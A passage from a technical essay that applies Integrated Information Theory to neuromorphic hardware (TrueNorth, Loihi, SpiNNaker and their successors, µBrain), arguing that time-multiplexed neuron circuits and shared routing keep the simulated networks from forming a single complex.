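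The controller and the neuron circuit also exchange signals, since in a clockless design each waits for the other to finish, so they could form a somewhat larger complex together. Determining whether they do would require a gate-level model of the controller, which nobody seems to have published.

Even these circuits may be idle for most of each time step. The Utah slides give a top speed of 21,000 time steps per second at low activity, so a pass can take less than 48 microseconds. At the normal 1,000 steps per second, a quiet core is idle more than 95% of the time. Unlike a silent neuron in the brain, a memory cell in an idle core cannot affect any other cell, whatever value it holds, until the next tick starts a new pass.

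### Loops between cores

A TrueNorth neuron sends its spikes to one input line on one core, which can be its own (*A Digital Neuromorphic Architecture Efficiently Facilitating Complex Synaptic Response Functions*, 2017). Users can therefore build networks with loops, within a core or between cores.

TrueNorth's routers send packets horizontally first and then vertically (Sawada, Taba and colleagues, 2016, *Breaking News*), so the routers do not form loops themselves when idle. Some influence can travel backwards only when heavy traffic fills the buffers.

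As in the generic design, cores form a loop with each other only over updates longer than a time step, because the scheduler holds arriving spikes until their assigned step. The chip drops any packet that arrives too late for its step.

TrueNorth would do best under IIT if some part of every core qualified as a macro unit. The chip would then have 4,096 macro units in a 64-by-64 grid. Each would have its own hardware, so the ban on sharing constituents would not be a problem. The routers would be a problem, because a packet to a distant core passes through the routers of the cores in between, and each part of a router can carry influence for only one unit. Links between neighbouring cores might survive this restriction, but most long-distance links would not.

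Even then, the result would depend on the network. Sawada and colleagues say IBM's main development tool produces convolutional networks, which pass signals from each layer to the next. If each core handled only one layer of a purely feedforward network, a set of cores running it would have a φs of zero at this grain. A network with loops might have a higher φs.

### Neurons that only look random

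TrueNorth's neurons can behave randomly in their inputs, leak and threshold. The 2026 formula gives a deterministic system a φs of zero, so TrueNorth could have a φs above zero only if this randomness were genuine.

A 2017 patent by members of the TrueNorth team, *Dual Deterministic and Stochastic Neurosynaptic Core Circuit* (Alvarez-Icaza, Arthur and colleagues), explains how stochastic neurons can work, though it does not name the chip. For a random input, the circuit draws a random number and compares it with the stored weight. If the weight is at least as large, the circuit raises or lowers the neuron's total by 1, depending on the weight's sign. Otherwise the total stays the same. For a random threshold, the circuit adds a random number to the stored threshold. In the patent's example, a neuron whose total is a quarter of the way up the random range fires in 25% of time steps.

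The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, which takes up 348 of the 1,272 gates. Preissl and colleagues used generators with configurable seeds so that the simulator could reproduce the chip's behaviour exactly. With the same seed and input, a neuron that uses these numbers fires at the same moments every time, so its firing is deterministic.

Hardware errors are the only remaining source of indeterminism. Suppose that one bit on the chip flips by mistake each day, on average. The chance of an error during a one-millisecond update is then about one in 86 million, and the intrinsic differentiation of the entire chip is about 0.00000002. The chip's φs could not exceed that even if every bit belonged to a single system. This error rate is invented for illustration, but the exact match with Compass would be hard to achieve if errors were common.

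The patent also covers a generator that produces truly unpredictable numbers. Adding one to each core would increase the maximum possible differentiation, but it would not give the neurons separate circuits or connect the idle memory cells.

### What the non-von Neumann design changes

IBM calls TrueNorth a new kind of computer, and the differences it cites are real. The cores don't run programs. Memory is next to the circuit that uses it, and a core works only when it has spikes to process or neurons to update.

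These differences matter less for IIT than for engineering. A fixed controller replaces the program, but the settings in memory play the same one-way role as the program in the 117-unit computer. Moving memory closer to the logic shortens the wires without changing which bits can affect which. Event-driven operation saves power by leaving circuits idle, which reduces their integration.

Parallelism is the strongest point in TrueNorth's favour. If every core reads a word at once, about 1.7 million memory bits are in use, compared with 512 for the conventional machine in the earlier example. But those bits are split into 4,096 groups that have no immediate effect on each other.

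The checklist from the small conventional computer gives these answers:

| Question | TrueNorth |
|---|---|
| Does some part drive the others without being affected by them? | Yes, the global clock and all the stored settings |
| Do stored values mostly just hold? | Yes, a core reads one word in 256 at a time |
| Does a shared circuit take one input at a time? | Yes, one neuron, one input line and one of four weights |
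| Does influence between large parts pass through a few units? | Yes, through the neuron circuit within a core and the router between cores |
| Do modules send signals one way only? | From settings to neuron circuit, always; between cores, it depends on the network |
| Does loading a new network change only stored bits? | Yes |

The only clear improvement is the lack of a single central bottleneck.

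Under IIT's published rules, TrueNorth therefore breaks up much as a conventional computer does, and no complex on it corresponds to the network it is running. This conclusion is derived from the rules. Given those rules, the part about the network deserves high confidence, because it follows from the shared circuit whichever formula for φs is used. If the sharing rule is wrong, the conclusion could change, but so could the conclusion about a supercomputer running Compass.

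The size of the largest complex on the chip is much less certain, because it depends on the controller and the signals it exchanges with the neuron circuit. That complex is probably no larger than the largest one in an ordinary processor, because a TrueNorth neuron circuit has 1,272 gates, while a modern processor core has millions.

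## Loihi and Loihi 2: clockless pipelines, learning and programmable neurons

TrueNorth's weakest points under IIT include its global clock, which drives every core, and its stored weights, which nothing on the chip can change. Intel's Loihi has no global clock, and its neurons' activity can change its weights, so it needs its own assessment.

Intel published Loihi in 2018 and Loihi 2 in 2021. The figures come from Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*.

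| | Loihi | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron cores | 128 | up to 128 |
| Neurons per core, at most | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Memory per core | 208 KB | 192 KB |
| State stored for each neuron | 24 bytes | 0 to 4,096 bytes |
| Neuron model | fixed circuit with adjustable settings | short program |
| Conventional processors on the chip | 3 | 6 |

The largest system built from these chips seems to be Hala Point, which Intel describes as 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with up to 1.15 billion neurons. It uses 140,544 neuron cores, or 122 per chip. TokenRing's syndicated article *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026) reports that Intel released a Loihi 3 in January 2026, but Intel does not appear to have announced one. Peddie's *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (2026) reports that, as of December, Intel's chief executive wanted to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one.

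### What the neurons in a core share

A Loihi core is a pipeline, a row of circuits that each do one part of the job and pass the result on. Davies (2019), in *Loihi Architecture overview*, names the main stages SYNAPSE, DENDRITE and AXON:

1. A spike packet arrives with a number in it. The SYNAPSE stage looks the number up in a table and reads a list of target neurons from memory, with a weight and a delay for each.
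2. An accumulator adds each weight to the target neuron's input sum. It keeps a separate sum for each coming time step, so a delayed spike counts in the right one.
3. The DENDRITE stage goes through the neurons in order. It reads each neuron's settings and state, adds the sum that is now due, and compares the total with the threshold.
4. If the neuron fires, the AXON stage looks up its destinations and sends the packets.

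The stages work at the same time on different neurons. While the AXON stage sends out neuron 40's spikes, the DENDRITE stage might be comparing neuron 41's total with its threshold, and the accumulator might be adding a weight to neuron 700's sum for the next time step. At that instant the three neurons use different circuits, though each uses the same circuits in turn, and the other thousand or so neurons are numbers in memory.

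A Loihi core reads several memories at once, and its accumulator handles up to four weights in parallel, so the stored values of perhaps a dozen neurons could matter on the first tick. This slightly raises the earlier limit of two neurons per core in any one system. But only one of the core's 1,024 neurons could be a macro unit, because every neuron needs the DENDRITE stage to update.

### "Physical artificial neurons and synapses"

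Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023) write in *Neuromorphic Computing*, an overview that reappeared as a preprint in 2025, that Loihi uses "a network of physical artificial neurons and synapses". However, no neuron on Loihi has its own circuit. The neurons are physical in the sense that memory cells hold their numbers, but this is also true of neurons in any simulation on a laptop. Diagrams can encourage the misunderstanding because they often draw the neurons side by side. Davies notes on one such diagram that it shows time-multiplexing "unrolled in space".

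The synapses are even less like separate devices. Davies (2018) lists 128 KB of synaptic memory per core and up to 128 million synapses per chip, or about one bit per synapse at that maximum. Loihi 2 can generate random connections from a single stored seed, so a core can use synapses that have no individual entry in memory.

Jung and colleagues also credit Loihi with mixing analog and digital signals, whereas Davies describes it as fully digital. Intel's announcement of Hala Point can mislead too, because it states that neurons "communicate directly with one another rather than communicating through memory". This is reasonable if it means that spikes do not go through one big main memory, but each spike still triggers a table lookup, a read of the weights and a write to the accumulator's memory. A modeller who took either description literally would give each neuron its own unit in the TPM,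 and the resulting assessment would not apply to the actual chip.

### Moving to the next time step without a clock

All the spikes from one time step have to arrive before any core uses them. Loihi's cores ensure this by exchanging special messages called barrier tokens. In a patent application that Intel filed in 2016, Davies, Lines and Tse (2018), in *Neuromorphic Core And Chip Traffic Control*, describe one way to do it:

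1. Each core updates its neurons and sends their spikes.
2. The core at the southeast corner of the chip then sends tokens to its neighbours to the north and west. Each of the other cores waits for its tokens before sending its own onwards.
3. The tokens use the same channels as the spikes and push any remaining spikes ahead of them. When the wave of tokens reaches the northwest corner, it turns back.
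4. As the returning wave passes a core, that core has received all its spikes and can start the next time step.

Some cores therefore start the next step while others are still waiting. A spike from a core already in the next step could reach one still in the old step, so each spike carries a time stamp, and the receiving core can store it for later.

The barrier gives the chip a well-defined state at the grain of one time step, but a step need not have a fixed length. In *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi*, Davies, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain that the chip can hold each step to a real-time interval, commonly a millisecond, or run as fast as traffic allows, so that the length varies from step to step. An analysis by time steps would therefore count events, whereas IIT's grain is a length of time.

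Loihi does better here than TrueNorth because its cores affect the barrier as well as being driven by it. For example, a slow core delays all the others. If the tokens travel up the mesh and back, the cores' barrier circuits form a loop around the whole chip. Each circuit has its own hardware, so the sharing rule is no obstacle. The loop somewhat resembles the ring counter described earlier, which forms a single complex under the 2023 formula.

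There are two problems with counting this loop in Loihi's favour. A core that is still updating its neurons does not pass a token on, whatever its neighbours do, so the loop is probably complete only while the tokens are moving. Even if the loop were a complex, it would have the structure of the synchronisation scheme. The barrier makes no difference at the grain of a whole time step, because it is designed to make the result independent of which core finished first.

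### Do clockless circuits integrate the pipeline?

"Clockless" needs qualification because, according to Intel's *Intro and New Tools* (2022), each controller in a Loihi core has its own "associated clock and logic cloud". The core therefore consists of many small blocks that each run on their own timing, so the general difficulties of modelling clockless chips still fully apply.

Clockless pipelines might seem promising under IIT because influence can run backwards through them as well as forwards. A stage cannot pass on its data until the next stage has room. In the textbook version, the Muller pipeline, each controller holds one bit. If that bit equals the next controller's bit, the controller copies the previous controller's bit. Otherwise it keeps its own.

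Suppose controllers 1 to 4 are in a row and all update together. Controller 1 can affect controller 2 only if bits 2 and 3 are equal, because otherwise controller 2 keeps its bit regardless. Controller 4 can affect controller 3 only if bits 2 and 3 differ, because if they are equal, copying and keeping give the same result. Both conditions can't be true at once, so at every moment some connection in the row has no effect in one direction, and cutting it in that direction changes nothing. A straight row of four or more controllers therefore has a φs of zero under either formula, and no complex in it can have more than three controllers.

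That derivation covers the simplest design. Loihi's pipeline also has loops, for instance where a stage reads a number from memory, changes it and writes it back. In some places the data determine how many times a stage repeats. A larger complex might exist in those parts. But other kinds of chips can be clockless too. Intel traces Loihi's design method to five generations of commercial Ethernet switches, and those switches should also have any integration the method produces.

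Clockless hardware might also be a source of real indeterminism, which can raise φs under the 2026 formula. When two messages reach a router at almost the same instant, a small circuit picks one to go first, and electrical noise can decide a near-tie. A fully clocked chip largely avoids this. On Loihi, however, the order rarely matters beyond the next few nanoseconds. Adding 3 and then 5 to a neuron's sum gives the same result as the reverse, and the barrier, which Davies and colleagues say exists partly to guarantee deterministic operation, waits for both. The noise that users can add to Loihi's neurons is pseudorandom, as on TrueNorth. Davies gives an error rate of 75% for biological synapses and 0% for silicon ones. Under the 2026 formula, that reliability limits φs to almost nothing.

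### Learning changes memory, not wiring

Each Loihi core has a learning engine, which updates weights according to rules that the user writes. One rule that Davies gives is a version of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection gets stronger if the source neuron fires just before the target and weaker if it fires just after:

new weight = *W* − *A*₋*x*₀*y*₁ + *A*₊*x*₁*y*₀

Here *x*₀ is 1 if the source neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise, and *y*₀ is the same for the target. The trace *x*₁ jumps when the source fires and then fades, and *y*₁ does the same for the target. *A*₋ and *A*₊ set the speed of learning. Suppose the weight *W* is 20, *A*₊ is 1/8, the source fired recently, leaving a trace of 40, and the target fires now. The weight rises by 40/8 = 5, to 25.

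Under IIT, Loihi's on-chip learning is an improvement on TrueNorth, whose fixed weights could not belong to a larger complex at any grain. With learning switched on, a weight affects the target neuron's total, the total affects whether the target fires, and the firing affects the weight. Because of this loop, the argument that excludes TrueNorth's weights at every grain does not apply to Loihi's. Loihi can adjust its neurons' thresholds in a similar way, but its routing tables and learning rules still affect other parts of the chip without being affected by them.

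The improvement is far from enough to produce a complex made of neurons and synapses. A core can hold about a million synapses, and its learning engine processes up to four at a time, so by the sharing rule the engine can't make each synapse part of a separate unit. Between updates, a weight only holds its value. A conventional processor can also rewrite its memory.

Learning also leaves the chip's TPM unchanged. In a hardware model of Loihi, learning only moves the system to another row of the TPM, as loading a new network does. In a model of the brain whose units are whole neurons, learning does change the TPM, because a stronger synapse changes how likely one unit is to turn another on.

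### Joining compartments

A Loihi neuron can consist of several compartments, modelled on the branches of a biological neuron. Each core has 1,024 compartments, so it can hold 1,024 neurons if each has a single compartment, but only 204 if each has five.

The DENDRITE stage handles compartments one at a time and uses a stack, a small store that returns the most recently added item first. If compartments 10, 11 and 12 form one neuron, the stage updates 10 and puts its output on the stack, then does the same for 11. When it reaches 12, it takes both values off and combines them with 12's own. According to Davies, it can add them, take the largest or the smallest, or let one through only if the other compartment has spiked.

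This does not make a larger physical unit out of several stored ones, because the three compartments share the pipeline and the stack with every other neuron in the core, so the sharing rule still applies to them. Within a time step, influence also runs only from earlier compartments to later ones, so 12 cannot affect 10. Even on a chip that gave each compartment its own circuit, a cut from 12 to 10 and 11 would make no difference, and the three would have a φs of zero over one step. In a biological neuron, by contrast, voltage spreads along the branches in both directions.

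### Is Loihi 2 a stored-program computer?

On Loihi 2 the user can replace the neuron model with a short program. The instructions Intel lists are mostly like those of an ordinary processor: read a value from memory, move it to a register, add, multiply, compare, and jump to another instruction if a flag is set. Another instruction sends a spike. The neuron in the generic core described earlier would need only a few of these instructions to read the total, add the new input, compare the result with the threshold, and, if the result is too low, jump past the instructions that send a spike and reset the total.

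Loihi 2 is a stored-program computer in the part of the core that updates neurons. A processor runs each neuron's program on that neuron's own small area of memory, while specialised circuits still handle the weights and the packets. The neuron update matters most for whether a virtual neuron is a unit. Loihi was already partly programmable, because its learning rules are also small programs.

Programmable neurons do not necessarily make Loihi 2 score lower than Loihi, because IIT's objection to conventional computers is about their wiring. The program's bits affect the update circuit, but as far as Intel's list shows, the neurons' programs cannot rewrite those bits. The settings on Loihi and TrueNorth have the same one-way role. Conditional jumps create a new loop: the numbers in the registers set the flag, the flag determines the next instruction, and the instruction changes the registers.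 Ordinary processors have loops like this, but the 117-unit computer works through a fixed table and has no equivalent of the jump. Loihi 2's update circuit could therefore contain a larger complex than Loihi's, for the same reason that a real processor core could contain a larger one than the 117-unit model.

Both generations also include complete conventional processors. Loihi has three small x86 cores and Loihi 2 has six microprocessor cores, which handle input, output and housekeeping. Davies and colleagues call this von Neumann processing an important and "perhaps surprising" ingredient. The chip contains any small complexes that such a microcontroller would contain on its own, unless they belong to a system with higher φs.

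### The verdict for each generation

Under IIT's published rules, Loihi breaks up into separate complexes, none of which corresponds to the network it runs. Learning, joined compartments and the lack of a clock don't change this, because 1,024 compartments still share one pipeline. This conclusion is about as certain as the one for TrueNorth. Loihi is somewhat more likely than TrueNorth to have a chip-wide complex, formed through its barrier circuits, but testing this would require a gate-level analysis of those circuits, which nobody seems to have published.

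The conclusion about the network is the same for Loihi 2 as for Loihi. The hardware is even further from having one circuit per neuron, with up to 8,192 neurons to a core. The size of Loihi 2's largest complex is more uncertain than Loihi's because its update circuit is programmable. If that circuit does contain a large complex, the reason would apply equally to conventional processors, so the complex would not distinguish Loihi 2 from them.

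## SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2: neurons as software on ordinary processors

SpiNNaker's neurons are data for a C program, which runs on the sort of ARM cores that the University of Manchester's *SpiNNaker* page calls "mobile phone processors". SpiNNaker has no neuron circuit, whereas Loihi 2 runs its neuron programs on a custom circuit.

*The SpiNNaker Project* (Furber, Galluppi and colleagues) describes the aim as a million-core computer that models large spiking networks in real time, so that one second of simulated activity takes one second to run. The machine in Manchester has 57,600 chips with 18 cores each, or 1,036,800 cores, according to Clarke's *SpiNNaker neuromorphic supercomputer reaches one million cores*. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure, still offered remote access to it in August 2026.

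*sPyNNaker* (Rhodes, Bogdan and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the software that runs spiking networks on the machine, gives further figures. Each core has 96 kB of its own memory, 32 kB for the program and 64 kB for data, and the cores on a chip share another 128 MB. The designers planned for about 1,000 neurons per core, but the standard software stores a target neuron's number in 8 bits, so it can address only 256.

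### One millisecond on one processor

The program does nothing until an interrupt arrives, a signal that makes the processor stop and run a particular piece of code. In a typical time step:

1. The core's timer raises an interrupt every 200,000 clock cycles, or once a millisecond at 200 MHz.
2. The processor adds the input due in this step to each neuron's stored current. It then updates the neurons one at a time and sends a packet for each one that fires. The packet contains only the neuron's number.
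3. A packet arrives from another core, perhaps in the middle of the update. Its interrupt outranks all the others, so the processor breaks off, puts the sender's number in a queue with room for 256 spikes, and carries on.
4. The processor looks up where the shared memory keeps the sender's connections. A separate copying circuit brings that list into the core's own memory while the processor returns to its neurons.
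5. When the copy is complete, another interrupt sets the processor to work on the list. Each entry gives a weight, a target neuron, a delay, and whether the connection excites or inhibits. The processor adds the weight to the target's input buffer, which has 16 slots, one for each of the coming time steps.
6. With no work left, the processor switches to a low-power state until the next interrupt.

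In Rhodes and colleagues' example, an entry has a weight of 589, a delay of 10 and neuron 12 as its target. The processor adds 589 to slot 10 of neuron 12's inhibitory buffer, and the spike affects neuron 12 when the simulation reaches that slot. The weight represents 1.15 nanoamperes, which rounding changes to 1.1504.

Oliver Rhodes told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that a standard computer moves data back and forth between its RAM and its processor, while neuromorphic systems keep information close to where they need it. SpiNNaker keeps its neurons' running totals close to the processor, but not most of the weights. A core's neurons can have far more connections than its 64 kB of data memory can hold, so their weights stay in the shared memory and move to the core when needed, much as data moves from RAM to the processor in a laptop. Reading a word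 from the shared memory takes more than 100 nanoseconds, compared with about 5 from the core's own memory.

### A million stored-program computers

Findlay and colleagues found that a small conventional computer breaks into complexes unrelated to the system it simulates. Each SpiNNaker core is itself a conventional computer, so this result needs less adapting here than it did for TrueNorth or Loihi.

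The argument about idle memory also applies here. A core's data memory has 16,384 words of 32 bits, and the processor uses one word at a time, so on any tick nearly all of the memory is idle and drops out. A neuron's voltage and its input currents are in separate words, so the processor never reads a neuron's whole state at once. Every neuron on the core also needs the same processor, so at most one of them could be a macro unit in any one system.

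That leaves the processor's own registers and control circuits, where a complex of unknown size might form. It would not be unique to SpiNNaker, because the ARM968 is an off-the-shelf design. Any other device with the same core in the same state would contain the same complex, unless the core's surroundings formed part of a larger one.

Connecting a million processors makes them no more integrated than one unless they affect each other in both directions. SpiNNaker's network is multicast, which means a router can copy one packet to many cores at once. This lets a spike affect many cores, but only from the sending core to the receiving ones.

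Spikes act sooner on a SpiNNaker core than on a TrueNorth core, where a scheduler holds them until a later time step. A SpiNNaker packet interrupts the receiving processor immediately, and Rhodes and colleagues estimate that a packet needs at most 25 microseconds to cross the whole machine. Two busy cores could therefore influence each other many times within a millisecond. But the loop between them runs through two programs, and most of it is inactive on a given tick. If an update is long enough to close the loop, each processor and router could carry influence for only one macro unit during that update, so the sharing rule applies again.

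The routers are a less clear case. TrueNorth's fixed routing order prevents closed loops in an idle mesh. SpiNNaker's routers follow tables set by software, and to keep the network from locking up, they drop packets that have waited too long. A ring of routers could in principle form a small complex, whose structure would come from the machine's layout. Such a complex is unlikely to arise because routing software normally ends each route at the target cores.

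SpiNNaker also lacks anything like the barrier between Loihi's time steps, which was Loihi's best candidate for a chip-wide complex. Rhodes and colleagues report that SpiNNaker has no hardware or software mechanism to synchronise its cores. The cores start together, and then each follows its own timer.

### Late and lost packets

Without synchronisation, packet timing varies. Clock crystals on different boards run at slightly different speeds. If two of them differed by ten parts in a million (an invented figure), the boards would drift apart by 10 microseconds every second, or one full time step in 100 seconds. A core can also fall behind when a heavy burst of incoming spikes interrupts its neuron update and delays it past the next timer event, so that its own spikes leave late. If more than 256 spikes are waiting, the queue overflows.

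Much of this does not affect the simulated network. As on Loihi, the order in which spikes arrive within a time step does not matter. But a spike that arrives after its time step ends takes effect one step late, and a lost spike has no effect, so two runs of the same network can produce different spikes.

That might look like an advantage under the 2026 formula for φs, which gives zero to a system whose next state is certain, but only if the timers and the packet's position are left out of the description. Suppose a neuron has a total of 8 and a threshold of 10, and a spike with a weight of 3 arrives in time to make it fire in nine runs out of ten. Someone who recorded only the firing would give it a probability of 0.9 and an intrinsic differentiation of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152. Someone who also recorded both timers and the packet's position would know in advance whether the neuron was going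 to fire, and would calculate zero.

At the grain of one tick, IIT's rules also give zero. If the system includes everything that affects the packet, only one next state is possible. If the system is a single core, the packet is outside it, and *Shannon information and integrated information*, a 2024 paper on IIT, treats everything outside a complex as background conditions. The formula fixes the background's current state, so an unpredictable packet doesn't make the core's next state less certain. Mayner and colleagues count only indeterminism that is intrinsic to the system, which they distinguish from noise added to it.

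Over a longer update, the late spike could add to the neuron's differentiation if the neuron were a macro unit, but the sharing rule allows only one neuron per core to be one. Whether the spike actually arrives late may not affect the score anyway, because the published method replaces signals from other units with random ones after the first tick.

A little of the variability may be indeterministic. When a signal crosses between two clocks, it can reach a latch just as the latch is reading, and electrical noise then determines whether the core registers the packet on this tick or the next. A time step has 200,000 ticks, so if packets arrive evenly over the step, this could move about one in 200,000 of them into the next step. Like any random error, this cannot join the cores into one system.

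For any one core, SpiNNaker's variability is therefore almost entirely noise from outside. This is an inference from the published rules, and only the part about differentiation depends on the 2026 formula. Under the 2023 formula, noise can only blur what a system specifies about itself, so SpiNNaker would gain nothing from it either.

### The same network on an ordinary cluster

Users describe their networks in PyNN, a Python interface that works with several simulators. They can run the same script on SpiNNaker and on NEST, a simulator for ordinary computers and clusters. Unlike TrueNorth and Compass, the two don't produce exactly the same spikes, partly because SpiNNaker rounds numbers more coarsely, but they simulate the same model.

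SpiNNaker and ordinary computers also use similar methods. Both update neurons at fixed intervals and process connections only when a spike arrives. Rhodes and colleagues took their input buffers from earlier work by Morrison and colleagues, who had developed them for simulations on ordinary distributed computers.

| | SpiNNaker | Cluster running NEST | Difference under IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Small ARM core without floating-point hardware | Large core with many more circuits | The cluster's core might contain a larger complex |
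| Weights | Shared memory on each chip | Main memory of each machine | None that matters |
| Spikes | One packet each, copied by routers | Batches of many spikes | None that matters, as both use shared links |
| Time steps | Each core follows its own timer | Processes wait for each other's batches | The cluster has two-way influence that SpiNNaker lacks |

The cluster does slightly better on the last point, because its processes exchange spikes at regular intervals and a slow one delays the rest, much as a slow core does on Loihi. That is probably not enough for a complex that spans the cluster, because a processor busy with its own neurons isn't affected by the others until it finishes.

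SpiNNaker's advantage is speed. It was the first platform to simulate the cortex under one square millimetre of brain surface in real time, according to the University of Manchester (2023), and it has since run a model of several cortical areas that takes up nearly half the machine. But φs does not depend on speed. When a model needs time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, users often leave the timer at one millisecond, so the simulation runs ten times slower than real time. This does not change the processor's TPM.

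Under IIT's published rules, SpiNNaker therefore gets the same verdict as an ordinary cluster. It breaks up into separate complexes, and none of them corresponds to the simulated network. Nobody seems to have published this assessment, but it is the most secure of those for the three original chips, because the argument never has to deal with an unfamiliar neuron circuit. Anyone who rejects the verdict for SpiNNaker would have to reject it for the cluster too. (A user could also give each neuron a processor to itself, which avoids sharing within a core and raises a separate question.)

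### SpiNNaker2 and its accelerators

The successor chip keeps the same design but has more cores and memory. *SpiNNaker2* (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes 152 ARM cores per chip, each with 128 kB of its own memory and a small program compiled in advance, and a further 2 GB of memory per chip. A timer still triggers the neuron updates, and incoming spikes still trigger the work on connections.

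The largest SpiNNaker2 machine is in Dresden and has 35,000 chips and over five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Sandia, a US national laboratory, runs a system called Braunfels for research related to nuclear deterrence (Sandia, 2025). The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany has a new one with 656,640 cores, according to Peddie's *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (2026). Sparxity is the new name of SpiNNcloud, the company that sells the machines.

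SpiNNcloud had announced a system of the same size for Leipzig University. BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) gives its capacity as at least 10.5 billion neurons, or about 16,000 per core, which is more than 60 times the number that share a circuit on TrueNorth.

The extra hardware in each SpiNNaker2 core could change the verdict. One accelerator calculates exponentials and logarithms, which many neuron models need. An exponential took about 100 clock cycles on the original SpiNNaker chip. The processor sends the accelerator a number and reads back the result, so in a simple design, influence inside the accelerator runs only from input to output. The accelerator then has a φs of zero at the grain of one tick.

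Another accelerator multiplies matrices using many small circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It uses far more bits at once than the processor does, but the circuits work side by side like the lanes of a graphics processor, so the same IIT analysis should apply to them. Each running total, like the one in TrueNorth's neuron circuit, has a φs of zero by itself.

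The true random number generator is more interesting because it draws on physical noise, and indeterminism can raise φs under the 2026 formula. But it produces its bits regardless of what the rest of the chip is doing, so, like a free-running clock, it cannot share a complex with any other part. As background for the processor, it is like a late packet. It contributes nothing at the grain of one tick, and over a longer update its noise could help only a macro unit that already qualified. Making the processor's own latches noisy would raise the ceiling on φs but make the chip useless as a computer.

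SpiNNaker2 can also adjust each core's clock speed and voltage to suit its workload. This improves one answer on the checklist, as the same feature does for many ordinary processors.

SpiNNaker2's software can also make the cores running a feedforward network influence each other in both directions. In a training method that Gonzalez and colleagues demonstrate, spikes travel forwards through the layers, then packets carrying error signals travel back. Training therefore adds loops that the network lacks when it only processes inputs. But the two directions are active in separate phases, and over an update that includes both phases, the processors are shared again. When the chip runs conventional neural networks, one core acts as a scheduler for the others, so the software brings back a central coordinator like those in the machines SpiNNaker2 competes with.

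Under IIT's published rules, SpiNNaker2, like SpiNNaker, forms separate complexes, none of which corresponds to the network. This conclusion is slightly less certain for SpiNNaker2, because a gate-level model might reveal loops inside its accelerators. Graphics processors contain similar circuits, so even a large complex in the accelerators would not distinguish SpiNNaker2 from conventional hardware.

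## Whether a change of circuit that leaves behaviour unchanged should change the verdict

The verdicts on the three chips depend mostly on how many neurons share a circuit and how spikes travel between them. Engineers can change either without changing the spikes. If we hold the network fixed and vary the hardware, we can see how much each affects the verdicts, and then ask whether it should, given that it makes no difference to behaviour.

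### One network on three kinds of hardware

Take four neurons, each of which fires in a time step if an odd number of the other three fired in the previous step. (A single threshold neuron can't follow this rule, but it keeps the arithmetic exact.)

Suppose one circuit updates all four neurons in turn. A neuron updated late still depends on which neurons fired in the previous step, so the hardware keeps two memory cells per neuron, one for the old step and one for the new. On each of the first four ticks, the circuit reads three old cells and writes one new cell. On the fifth, it copies the new cells over the old ones. Influence runs only one way on each tick, so no set of two or more cells has a φs above zero.

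With two circuits serving two neurons each, a time step takes three ticks instead of five, and φs is still zero for the same reason. With four circuits, all four neurons change at once, so the hardware needs only one cell per neuron. This is the single XOR core from the packet-network example, so φs is 4 under the 2023 formula. All three machines produce the same spikes, but at this grain φs is above zero only when no neurons share a circuit.

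Under the 2026 formula, if each cell makes one error per million updates, the machine with four circuits again scores about 0.0000058, while every group of cells in the other two machines scores zero. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so these results are derived here.

Longer updates make the change more gradual. Under the no-sharing rule, a system can't have more neurons as macro units than it has circuits:

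| Neurons per circuit | Circuits for 256 neurons | Neurons that can be macro units in one system |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | at most 1 |
| 2 | 128 | at most 128 |
| 1 | 256 | up to 256 |

These are upper limits, and each neuron must also meet the other conditions for a macro unit. But even with only two neurons per circuit, no complex can have all the network's neurons as its units.

### Which matters more, shared circuits or shared links?

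Suppose a chip gives every neuron its own circuit but sends all spikes over one shared link. Like the latch in the four-unit core, the link can serve only one neuron in the system, so φs is zero.

| | Shared packet network | A separate wire for each connection |
|---|---|---|
| 256 neurons per circuit | At most one neuron per core can be a unit, and few of those can affect each other | At most one neuron per core can be a unit, and those can affect each other |
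| One neuron per circuit | Every neuron can be a unit, but few can affect each other | Every neuron can be a unit, and all can affect each other |

Either time-multiplexing or shared routing is therefore enough to keep the network from being a complex, so an engineer would have to remove both to change the verdict. In Loihi, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker as built, time-multiplexing matters more because it excludes nearly all of a core's neurons whatever the wiring, and routing matters only for the few that remain. The routing argument is also less certain, because it depends on traffic and router details.

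### One neuron per SpiNNaker processor

SpiNNaker's users can try part of this by putting a single neuron on each core. The million-core machine would then run about a million neurons, compared with about 265 million at 256 per core.

This arrangement satisfies the no-sharing rule for the processors. It may also avoid using the memory that the cores on a chip share. If each connection takes one 32-bit word, a neuron with 10,000 incoming connections needs 40 kB, which fits in a core's own 64 kB of data memory.

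But giving a neuron its own processor doesn't make the neuron a unit. Its stored numbers still sit idle in memory on nearly every tick, so the busy part of the processor scores higher without them. At best, the unit would be some part of the ARM core, and its structure would come from the processor's design. Those units would still have to communicate through shared routers.

### A digital chip with a circuit for every neuron

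A few digital chips avoid time-multiplexing. *μBrain* (Stuijt, Sifalakis and colleagues, 2021) describes one with 336 neurons, each with its own circuit. The chip has no global clock and uses addressed packets only to communicate with the outside world. Its neurons form a layer of 256, with random connections among about 30% of the possible pairs, followed by layers of 64 and 16.

The neurons don't share an adder, but each layer has a shared arbiter, a circuit that puts incoming spikes in order:

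1. Arriving spikes each set a bit in the arbiter's register.
2. The arbiter picks one spike and selects the weights that belong to it.
3. Every neuron in the layer adds its own weight to its own total at the same moment. A neuron whose total overflows sends a spike.
4. The arbiter returns the remaining spikes to the start and repeats until none are left.

µBrain therefore updates its neurons in parallel but delivers its spikes one at a time. Frenkel and colleagues describe a related compromise, in which every neuron has its own circuit while the synapses take turns.

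Under IIT's rules, µBrain does better than TrueNorth or Loihi because, as far as its neuron circuits go, all 336 neurons could be macro units. But its arbiter causes the same difficulty as a router. The layers of 64 and 16 send nothing back to the layer of 256, so they can't join a complex with it. In the handwritten-digit test that Stuijt and colleagues ran, the network didn't use the connections within the layer of 256, so it had no feedback at the grain of whole neurons.

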